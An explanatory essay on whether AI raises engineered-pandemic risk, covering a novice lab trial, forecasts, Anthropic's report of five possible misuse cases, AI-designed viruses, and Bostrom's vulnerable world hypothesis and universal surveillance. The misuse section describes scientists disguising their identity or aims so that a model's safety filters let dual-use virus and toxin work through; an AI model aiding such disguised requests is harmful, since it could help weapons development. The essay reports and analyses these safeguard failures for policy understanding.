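Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

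A real attempt would be harder than the trial in some ways, because participants had the equipment and materials ready and did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks to work and four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. A determined person could take longer and learn to use the models better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

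Most importantly, the models in the trial are now old. The newest came out in August 2025, during the trial's last few weeks, and developers have since released much stronger ones. No comparable hands-on trial of the 2026 models appears to have come out by early December 2026. One of the trial's investigators, writing for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, wants such trials about twice a year. This one cost $1.9 million, about as much as some written tests, but it took four people over a year, and companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

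### What forecasters expected and how they reacted

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues found in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most had expected AI to help a great deal.

| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
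| Median forecast of all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest from the truth, perhaps because people who have done something for years forget how hard it was to learn. But only 17 virologists took part, and Parry and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from one experiment.

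The institute had also asked forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The damage option makes this threshold slightly easier to meet than the one in the July survey. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept theirs the same and nine raised theirs.

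That is a small revision for such a surprising result, but it seems reasonable. The trial tested only whether AI helps novices, and a pandemic could also start in other ways, such as a laboratory accident. The forecasters also said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices would succeed with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

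The starting figure of 0.3% is also hard to reconcile with the earlier survey. By the time the second group answered, o3 had already passed the virology test that the first group had said would raise the yearly risk to 1.5%. The second group were different people and may have thought less of the test. Or people may overestimate how far they would revise their forecasts when asked to imagine a frightening result. The middle half of the second group's answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so we shouldn't read much into any single median.

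In the two surveys, experts first expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, then expected it to help novices much more than it did in practice.

### Is knowledge or hands-on skill the bottleneck?

"Tacit knowledge" means skills that people find hard to put into words and usually learn by doing. If making a pathogen depends mainly on tacit knowledge, a chatbot that answers questions perfectly might still be of little use to a novice. If it depends mainly on information that a chatbot can provide, the danger will grow as chatbots improve.

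Those who doubt that AI has changed much can point to the trial and to some evidence from professional scientists. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. If trained scientists who use the models still find experiments slow, we should not expect beginners to find them easy.

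Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, takes the threat seriously but notes that although a model may be able to write a plan, someone still needs materials, equipment and a laboratory to carry it out. In October 2026, he judged that AI had not yet removed those barriers (Panjabi 2026, *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*).

Other specialists think this reassurance is fragile. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, divide tacit knowledge into routine skills and expert judgement. They accept that judgement, such as working out why an unfamiliar experiment has failed, is a real barrier and can take years to acquire. But they say people can learn the basic techniques in weeks, and the simplest forms of biological misuse require nothing more. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related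 subjects in 2022, and thousands of students, some still at school, take part in an international genetic engineering competition every year.

The trial gives this argument some support. Experts had expected one of the tasks to be difficult because it relies on practised technique, but 55% of the people without AI managed it. Five people completed all the core tasks without AI or a teacher.

However, the number of biology graduates also counts against the case for worry. If basic skills were the only obstacle, more than 100,000 Americans would overcome it every year, yet bioterrorism has killed very few people. Either hardly anyone with the skills wants to misuse them, or misuse on a large scale is harder than Jia and colleagues suggest. Outsiders can't easily judge their claim about the simplest route, because nobody should describe that route in public.

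The trial's result looks less reassuring after a reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, it found that only 29 people in the AI group had used a plan that could have worked, not 56 as it had first seemed. Twelve completed the task, so the success rate among people with a sound plan was about 41%, not 21%. The lower figure had suggested that participants lacked practical skill, but the models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

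This suggests a new trial might find more uplift, but it doesn't show how much. Some of the people with faulty plans would probably have failed in the lab anyway, and better advice on one task may not help with the others.

Studies of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes an experiment in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on such tasks as novices with only the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute also reports that novices have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help.

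Both sides agree that AI already helps novices with planning, that it helped them much less with practical work in 2025, and that nobody has published a good measurement for current models. They disagree about how much of the remaining difficulty comes from a lack of good advice.

Automation could eventually make laboratory skill less of a barrier to engineering a pathogen. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses a study of a Shanghai laboratory where AI turns a written request into an experiment and controls the machines that carry it out. The person making the request needs less skill than before, but people built the laboratory, kept it supplied and stepped in when equipment failed. Turner also notes that the study didn't test whether novices could use the laboratory for dangerous work.

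Panjabi suggests deciding in advance what would count as evidence that the barriers are falling. He would look for three things:

- someone without advanced training who uses AI to solve an experimental problem that used to require expert judgement
- an order to a DNA manufacturer, or a request to an automated laboratory, for a dangerous sequence that AI had generated
- proof that AI has greatly reduced the practical experience that dangerous work requires.

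He pairs each of these with a response, such as independent testing of models before release. This seems more useful than arguing over whether a chatbot has answered a dangerous question, since a correct answer alone is weak evidence of what the person could do with it.

To estimate the risk of extinction, it may be better to study experts than novices. A novice who managed to recreate a known virus could cause a terrible epidemic, but the highest estimates depend on someone designing a pathogen much worse than any in nature, which would probably take experts. The 2026 review suggests that AI helps experts work faster and solve problems, and lets scientists in neighbouring fields fill gaps in their knowledge. METR warns that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run, because it is difficult to recruit them and to measure success at something new.

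### Developers' risk thresholds

AI companies test their models for dangerous biological abilities and add safeguards once a model might cross a threshold. For years, written tests could reassure the companies because a model that knew less than experts was unlikely to help experts much, but this reasoning fails once models outperform them.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models were clearly well below the level needed to give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous research. Its safeguards therefore concentrated on stopping novices from recreating known weapons. The company says it "cannot make that same assurance" for its present models. It released Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of dual-use biology and describes them as a precaution.

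A company may add safeguards as a precaution because it can't rule out that its model would enable an attack, even if it hasn't shown that the model would. The tests are also becoming less informative. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that many test questions no longer help to tell models apart. Recent models have improved mainly on the hardest questions, which researchers think are more relevant to real dangers. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) raises the concern that such tests are far from an estimate of the actual risk.

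### Five cases of possible misuse

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which its products were used in ways that could support biological weapons development. It believes no company had published such an account before. Three cases involved research on viruses and two involved toxins. The users were working scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, and they had disguised who they were or what they were doing. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not accuse the scientists of intending harm, and it withheld their names and countries.

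The amount of help varied. In one case, safety filters confined a researcher to some of Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly helped with clerical work, data analysis and planning. In another, a more capable model, Opus 5, drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, and the filters didn't stop it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The filters also let most of the toxin research through. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, but the toxin researchers were specialists working on new compounds that might become medicines or poisons.

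The outside experts who read the report in advance were alarmed. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for defence against biological weapons, told the New York Times that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Susan Monarez, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world evidence in the report that people were covertly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens. Both comments appear in Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

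These readings go further than the evidence Anthropic published. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told Volz that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, though he found it concerning that one project was intended for a military institute. When Anthropic examined a month of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

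The cases still matter because the people involved already had training and, in some cases, laboratories. A trial of novices can't measure how much AI helps such people. The cases also show the limits of judging requests one at a time, since the same request might come from a vaccine researcher or a weapons programme. Anthropic concludes that companies should offer their models' most advanced biological abilities only to users they have reason to trust, and Weber wants the same restriction.

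### AI-designed viruses

In the summer of 2026, news spread that researchers had used AI to design complete viruses. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, an article by engineers who work on vaccines and health security, describes the work. The researchers used models that learn patterns in genetic code, much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, to write full sets of genetic instructions. Some of the designs worked when the researchers built and tested them in a laboratory.

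The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and might one day help treat antibiotic-resistant infections. The developers of Evo 2, one of the models, excluded from its training data viruses that infect humans, animals or plants, and it performed poorly on proteins from human viruses. The engineers also stress that a design on a computer is several steps away from a threat, and that each step gives others a chance to intervene. They support continuing the research, but want safeguards to improve along with it.

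Guerra (2026) is more worried. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, she argues that governments need several layers of defence before AI's ability to help make biological weapons becomes undeniable. But she also thinks there is still time, so she and the engineers differ more in tone than in what they recommend.

The experiment is some evidence of how quickly people are learning to design viruses, but very little evidence of whether a virus that could kill everyone is possible. Fodor gave a 10% chance that people would learn to make such a pathogen within a century if it were possible at all. If AI made that certain, his overall estimate would rise only tenfold, from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 50,000, because he would still doubt that the pathogen was possible and that every defence would fail. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 already assumes rapid progress in biotechnology, so news of such progress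 gives him less reason to raise it.

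## Why has universal surveillance been proposed?

Researchers test AI models to find out whether more people can now do dangerous biology. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers a more extreme case, in which a technology lets almost anyone cause a catastrophe. Bostrom argues that governments might have to monitor everyone continuously to prevent one, and that every country would have to take part. This is the best-known argument for universal surveillance, but it applies only if such a technology is coming, and Bostrom doesn't claim to know whether it is.

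### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than good policy. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. If there is a black ball in the urn and research continues, someone will eventually draw it.

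Bostrom illustrates what a black ball might look like by asking what would have happened if a nuclear bomb could be made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and scientists later learned that a bomb actually needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to make. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one.

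In this "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because he would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing. If the American government had closed every physics department, some of the dismissed physicists would have worked out the reason. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. Nobody could have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from the world. After losing a few cities, governments would have turned to paid informants, police raids and constant monitoring. Bostrom regards this as the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, rival factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

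The story suggests that humanity was lucky with nuclear physics, but it isn't evidence of a similar danger in biology. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) thinks we should be slow to rule one out. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. He also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and would find the idea of one that consumed the whole planet absurd. Once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could start such a fire. Nielsen has made only rough checks of the chemistry, but the example shows why our failure to think of a black ball is weak evidence that none exists.

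### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Put simply, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact statement is more careful. If technology continues to develop, people will at some point gain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The exception is a civilisation that "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He thinks the world is in that condition now, and he gives it three features:

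1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't reliably detect and stop every individual or small group that prepares an illegal act, even one that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

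He defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Today, 15% of humanity is about 1.2 billion people. That share is more than twice the combined share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. The Great Depression reduced world output by 15% at most, and output mostly recovered within a few years.

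Bostrom sets the threshold well short of extinction because he is asking when a disaster would be bad enough to justify drastic remedies. He also describes a stricter version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe, but most of his argument doesn't depend on it, so some of the best reasons for doubting that a pandemic would cause extinction don't count against that argument. Survivors on remote islands might save the species, but a pandemic that killed 15% of humanity would still count as devastation.

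The hypothesis has no date, so it is also hard to compare with the probabilities that Ord and others give for this century. It could be true because of an invention 300 years from now, even if the risk before 2100 is close to zero. And Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 could be right even if no technology ever makes devastation "extremely likely".

Nielsen points out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology that people might ever invent. He suggests a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governance stays as weak as it is now. He sees a range of positions between the two. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume that the world is friendly without arguing for it.

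### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could devastate civilisation.

| Type | Example | Cause of the devastation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, and a few of them want to |
| 2a | "Safe first strike" | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon |
| 2b | "Worse global warming" | Huge numbers of people each do slight damage for their own benefit |
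| 0 | "Surprising strangelets" | A technology that seems safe has a hidden flaw, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Engineered pathogens could fit more than one of Bostrom's types. He mentions biological weapons as a possible source of Type 2a, since states might race to build them. But a pathogen that a small group could make is the leading example of Type 1, because a disease spreads by itself.

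Bostrom compares two teams, each with five semi-skilled people who work for a year. The first team builds one bulky nuclear bomb. It could destroy part of a city, but most cities would survive even if several teams succeeded. The second team makes a pathogen that could kill billions of people after a single release. The two weapons are equally hard to make, but only the pathogen clearly puts civilisation at risk, since one success anywhere would be enough. He thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years if such a pathogen were that easy to make.

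This is a thought experiment, and biology today is nowhere near what it describes. Aum Shinrikyo had far more than five people and a year but failed to make a biological weapon that could kill on a large scale.

### How the risk grows with the number of capable people

The argument about Type 1 rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose that N people are able to cause a catastrophe and that each has a probability p of doing so. The earlier formula for combining yearly risks works here too, with people in place of years. The chance that at least one person acts is:

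1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

If p is one in a million, 30,000 capable people give a chance of 3%, and a million give 63%.

The result also depends on the period p covers. If p is one in a million per century, 30,000 people give a 3% chance over the century, which is close to Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. If p is one in a million per year, they give a 95% chance over a century.

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos used this formula to ask how long a technical civilisation should expect to last. To estimate N, he counted the author names on scientific articles about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.5 million, of which roughly 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. A later paper, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), applies a yearly p of one in a million to these 180,000 people. It also considers a case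 in which an attack would need so much money and staff that only 2,755 people or organisations could manage it.

| Capable people or groups | Chance in one year | Chance in a century | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,755 | 0.3% | 24% | 251 years |
| 30,000 | 3% | 95% | 23 years |
| 180,000 | 16% | Over 99.9% | About 4 years |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | About 8 months |

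These alarming results depend on two unknown numbers, p and the number of people able to devastate civilisation. If 180,000 people had been able to do so since 2008, and p had been one in a million a year, the world would have had only about a 4% chance of reaching 2026 unharmed. So either very few of those authors have the ability, or p is much lower. Sotos says that far fewer than 180,000 people were engineering organisms when he wrote.

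The formula also assumes several things about the people and the technology:

- Everyone in N can complete the whole task, including the release, and no attack fails.
- Everyone has the same p, and it doesn't change over time.
- Each person decides independently of the others.
- Nobody develops a defence that works.

None of these assumptions is quite true. Real attackers often fail, and some need a team, which gives the police more chances to hear about the plan. Skill and motive may also be related. Training might screen out dangerous people, or someone might acquire the skills in order to destroy civilisation. As Sotos notes, if one capable person is certain to act, everyone else's probability of acting, p, is irrelevant.

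Sotos thinks his figures are a best case, because differences between people make survival less likely for the same average p. He is right about the effect of those differences, but uncertainty about the average makes survival more likely. Suppose a million people are capable, and p is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion a year. The chance of devastation within ten years is almost 100% in the first case and 1% in the second, so overall it is about 50%. Putting the average of the two values into the formula would give 99%.

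Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide, but he offers no data for this. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Their rarity matters a great deal while few people are capable of causing one, but extremely wide access could make up for it. If one person in a billion belonged to the residual, a group of a million capable people would have only a 0.1% chance of including at least one of them. If everyone on Earth were capable, that chance would be over 99.9%.

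### Why Bostrom thinks other remedies fall short

Bostrom considers several less drastic ways to deal with a black ball. He thinks many are worth trying but that none would protect civilisation in general.

One way to prevent engineered pandemics would be to stop inventing things. This would require almost everyone to give up research, which isn't realistic. Even if it worked, Nick Bostrom would count the resulting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose most of its potential.

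A more modest version is differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people will eventually invent everything that is possible, the order matters, because a defence that arrives before the weapon, or soon after it, may prevent or shorten the period of danger. Bostrom would like scientists to think twice before hastening work that makes biological weapons easier to build, and to favour work such as disease surveillance. He rejects the excuse that someone else will make the discovery anyway, because a scientist whose work did not bring a discovery forward would be wasting time and money, and even a month's delay could matter if the danger is high.

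Nielsen likes this idea but thinks it is incomplete. Markets tend to provide too little safety, because a company that makes the world safer can't charge everyone who benefits. He suggests that taxes on technologies that harm other people might help, though he doesn't claim to have a full solution. Bostrom himself warns that differential development may only delay a danger, rather than remove it for good, if the defence is far harder to build than the weapon.

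Changing people's motives seems even less promising to Bostrom. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type 1 technologies by only 5% or 10%, because we don't know how destructive the technology would be. It might let one person kill a million people, a hundred million, or everyone, and he treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. There are 3.9 such steps between one million and eight billion, and halving the number of attackers offsets only 0.3 of a step. That is about 8% of the range, which agrees with his estimate.

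However, this result applies to technologies that are already very likely to devastate civilisation. When the risk is low, halving p roughly halves it. Under the formula for N people, halving p from one in a million cuts the risk from 3% to 1.5% if 30,000 people are capable, but only from almost 100% to 99.3% if ten million are. Efforts to reduce violent extremism, or to screen the few specialists who first master a technique, could therefore reduce the risk substantially before access becomes widespread. Bostrom agrees that screening could help in those early years.

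Secrecy may fail because other scientists can make the same discovery, which is the problem Szilard faced in the thought experiment. Bostrom adds that most scientists are rewarded for publishing quickly and have little training in judging what is dangerous. When some researchers tried to restrict work on bird flu, the dispute may have drawn more attention to the results than ordinary publication would have. Controls on materials can help when an attack needs something rare, but not when everything it needs is already in common use.

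Threats of punishment deter most people, but they don't deter the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation whatever happened to them. Because such a person might go ahead even if arrest were certain, the police would have to stop them before the attack.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom therefore turns to preventive policing. Many police forces already try to prevent terrorist attacks, but they accept that some will succeed. Even one failure might be unacceptable if the technology could kill billions at once. States would have to watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack, including people who had never attracted suspicion.

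Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" illustrates universal surveillance with an imaginary system called the High-tech Panopticon, named after an eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag would continuously send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI would identify what the wearer was doing and which objects were nearby.

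If the AI finds something suspicious, it sends the recording to a "patriot monitoring station". There a "freedom officer" watches and listens, and may ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view. The officer can also send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Someone who ignores repeated warnings may face arrest. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors, which would include most buildings and vehicles.

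The system has some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can hide faces and names unless an investigation needs them. Other people and AI tools monitor the officers to prevent abuse. In one variation, the system sends an anonymous recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens and passes it to the authorities only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how a government might use such a system.

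He says that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world output. The table compares this claim with International Monetary Fund figures for 2019 from DBnomics' *World* and World Bank figures for 2025 from FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*.

| Year | World population | Yearly cost at $140 each | World output | Share of output |
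|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.7 billion | $1.08 trillion | $87.3 trillion | 1.2% |
| 2025 | 8.2 billion | $1.15 trillion | $118.4 trillion | 0.97% |

On these figures, the cost was slightly above 1% of world output when the paper came out and is slightly below it now. Bostrom may have used a measure that adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, which gives a higher figure for world output. The growth in output since 2019 is also partly due to inflation, which would probably have raised the cost of the system too. That cost is about 40 times what the United States spends on biodefence.

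The $140 is a hypothetical price. Bostrom doesn't add up the cost of the tags, computers and officers, and says only that falling prices may soon make the system affordable. He suggests it might even save money by preventing ordinary crime and reducing the need for courts and prisons. Those savings would depend on how well the system worked, and he doesn't try to show that it would reliably catch an attacker.

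Bostrom also argues that waiting until the threat is obvious might be dangerous. A laboratory could publish a discovery one week, and a blogger could explain how to misuse it the next. Governments might then have hours or days to respond, but a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. They could build it in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this creates a danger he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch the whole system on.

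As a partial safeguard, he suggests running the system only with the permission of several independent bodies and showing officials only the information they need. Nielsen is more hesitant about universal surveillance and suspects there are other solutions. But he thinks it is worth asking whether anyone could design a system that suppresses catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are today.

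### Why every country would have to take part

If someone in one country could start a pandemic that killed billions, every other country would be in danger however well it watched its own citizens. Bostrom therefore thinks it would be unacceptable for even one state to refuse to monitor its people, including a well-run democracy with a constitutional right to privacy. He compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

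The arithmetic partly supports this argument. Suppose a million people are capable, p is one in a million, and perfect monitoring covers all of them except 30,000 in one country that refuses. The risk falls from 63% to 3%, but if p is a yearly figure, the 30,000 still give a 95% chance of catastrophe within a century. The real risk might be higher, because people who wanted to attack would have a reason to move to that country.

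Monitoring citizens also does not restrain governments. In the "safe first strike" scenario, the danger comes from states that fear one another. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic policing might make war between them more likely, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that could tax, conscript and persuade their populations effectively.

For both reasons, Bostrom adds global governance, meaning a reliable way to make states cooperate even when they have strong reasons not to. *How vulnerable is the world?*, a 2021 essay by Bostrom and van der Merwe based on the paper, lists three forms it could take, without choosing between them: a world government, one dominant power, or a very robust system of cooperation between states. The original paper allows for a superpower that imposes its will on everyone else in an emergency, and Bostrom acknowledges that his argument doesn't require the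 process to be fully legitimate.

He doubts that states would organise this quickly once they saw the danger. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers knew that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of negotiation brought only limited disarmament. He mentions one success, the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. But giving up those chemicals did not leave any country open to attack.

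It is also unclear how much pressure on other countries would be enough, which the research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question. The agenda gives AI-enabled surveillance as an example of such intervention and refers readers to Bostrom.

### What Bostrom claims

News reports have often made the argument sound like a recommendation. After Bostrom gave a talk about the paper in April 2019, the technology site Futurism reported that he thought mass surveillance "will be necessary" to save humanity from its own inventions. But he told Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" (*Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*).

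The misreading is understandable, because Bostrom writes in the paper's opening summary for policymakers that civilisation "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He is describing what it would take to have a general ability to survive any invention that suddenly lets individuals kill hundreds of millions of people. He doesn't say that such an invention exists or is certain to come.

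The need for the Panopticon also follows partly from his definitions. A Type 1 technology is one that would make devastation extremely likely under present conditions. If vaccines, protective equipment or controls on materials were enough to prevent that, the technology wouldn't be Type 1. Someone who expects defences to keep up with biotechnology can therefore accept the argument's logic and still see no need for the Panopticon.

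Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He suggests that governments might start with narrower measures, such as closer oversight of laboratories, while remembering that these cover only some of the possible dangers.

He also doesn't say whether universal surveillance and stronger global governance would be good overall. He warns that they could protect despots from rebellion, let a majority impose its beliefs on everyone else, and leave people nowhere to turn if a world government went wrong. He says he covers these dangers only briefly because he thinks readers already know them, not because he finds them unimportant.

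Bostrom concludes that the possibility of a black ball gives us a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, though other reasons may outweigh it. He adds that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, so someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the world is vulnerable has about a tenth as much reason to support these measures as someone who is certain of it. Bostrom gives no probability, so readers need their own estimate to judge how much weight to give the argument.

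## Would universal surveillance work, and at what price?

No government has built anything like Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, so we can judge how well it would work only from arithmetic and the record of smaller programmes that collected data on whole populations. Neither gives much reason to expect near-perfect prevention, although a good system might reduce the danger a great deal. Universal surveillance could also lead to a tyranny that nobody could overthrow.

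### Eight million false alarms

Suppose, as an illustration, that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people would release a catastrophic pathogen if they could. That is one in a million, roughly the share Bostrom finds plausible. Suppose too that a monitoring system flags 99.9% of these would-be attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These error rates are invented, and a real system might do much worse. A single check of the whole population would have these results:

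| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers | 7,992 | 8 |
| Everyone else | About 8 million | About 7.99 billion |

If a surveillance system judged each person correctly 99.9% of the time, and innocent people outnumbered attackers by a million to one, only about one flagged person in 1,000 would be an attacker. The 0.1% error rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every attacker.

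A system that watched people continuously would keep making mistakes. If it assessed everyone again each day, and its errors on different days were unrelated, it would flag about 31% of innocent people at least once a year. In practice it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, which would spare most of the public but make life miserable for a few, such as microbiologists.

Governments could perhaps handle eight million alarms a day if each took only a few minutes to clear. At ten minutes each, about 170,000 officers working eight-hour days could keep up. If each alarm took a week to investigate, governments would need 40 million officers.

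The eight attackers the system misses could matter more than the false alarms, because one successful release might be enough. The danger they pose depends on how hard the attack is. The next table assumes that the authorities stop everyone the system correctly flags and that each remaining attacker tries once.

| Chance that each remaining attacker succeeds | Chance of a catastrophe with no system (8,000 attackers) | Chance with the system (8 attackers) |
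|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 57% |
| 1% | Almost 100% | 7.7% |
| 0.01% | 55% | 0.08% |

An imperfect system would be extremely useful in the last two rows. It would do worst when the attack is easy, the case that led Bostrom to consider universal surveillance. To bring the risk in the top row down to 1%, the system could miss at most one attacker in 80,000.

### Better data, repeated checks and AI review

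Checking people more than once can reduce errors. Suppose that the authorities add a second and a third check, each with the same error rates as the first, and that the errors of each check are independent of the others.

| Rule | False alarms | Attackers missed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 8 million | 8 |
| Flag people only if two checks out of two agree | 8,000 | 16 |
| Flag people if either of two checks does | 16 million | 0.008 |
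| Flag people if at least two checks out of three do | 24,000 | 0.024 |

The last rule cuts false alarms by more than 99% and leaves about a 2% chance of missing anyone, but only if the checks make unrelated mistakes. Much of biology is dual use, so preparations for an attack may look like legitimate research, and every check may be wrong about the same person. If 1% of would-be attackers looked innocent on all the available data, the system would miss 80 of them however many checks it ran.

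AI models could carry out the extra checks cheaply. They might also use context, such as whether someone works at a vaccine company. But several models that analyze the same recordings will probably make some of the same mistakes. Data more closely connected to a weapon, such as DNA orders, might distinguish attackers from everyone else more reliably, though collecting it wouldn't require watching the whole population.

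It would also be very hard to measure the system's accuracy. Companies that detect credit-card fraud can learn from a huge number of past cases, but Tin and colleagues found only 33 biological attacks in 50 years, and none caused a pandemic. If a system misses a share m of attackers, the chance that it catches n of them in a row is (1 − m)<sup>n</sup>. A system that missed 8.7% of attackers would still have a 5% chance of catching all 33. To show with 95% confidence that it missed no more than 0.1%, it would have to catch about 3,000 known attackers in a row.

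Developers could test a surveillance system on simulated plots, but they would learn only how well it detects the plots they had thought of. A government that trusted such a test might neglect its other defences.

### What bulk surveillance has achieved

The best-documented real case is a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that collected nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies. It began soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The records included the time and length of each call and the numbers involved, but not what anyone said.

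Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*, explained to Congress how the NSA used telephone records. Analysts started from a number that they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. They could then retrieve that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and the contacts of those in turn. If every telephone had 100 contacts, with no overlap, a single starting number would lead to about a million others.

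Medine chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that examined the programme after the contractor Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), which had access to classified material, concluded that the programme had "shown minimal value" in protecting the country from terrorism. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

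In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect. He wasn't planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. The records sometimes provided more leads about known suspects, or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection, but the leads mostly duplicated the FBI's own work.

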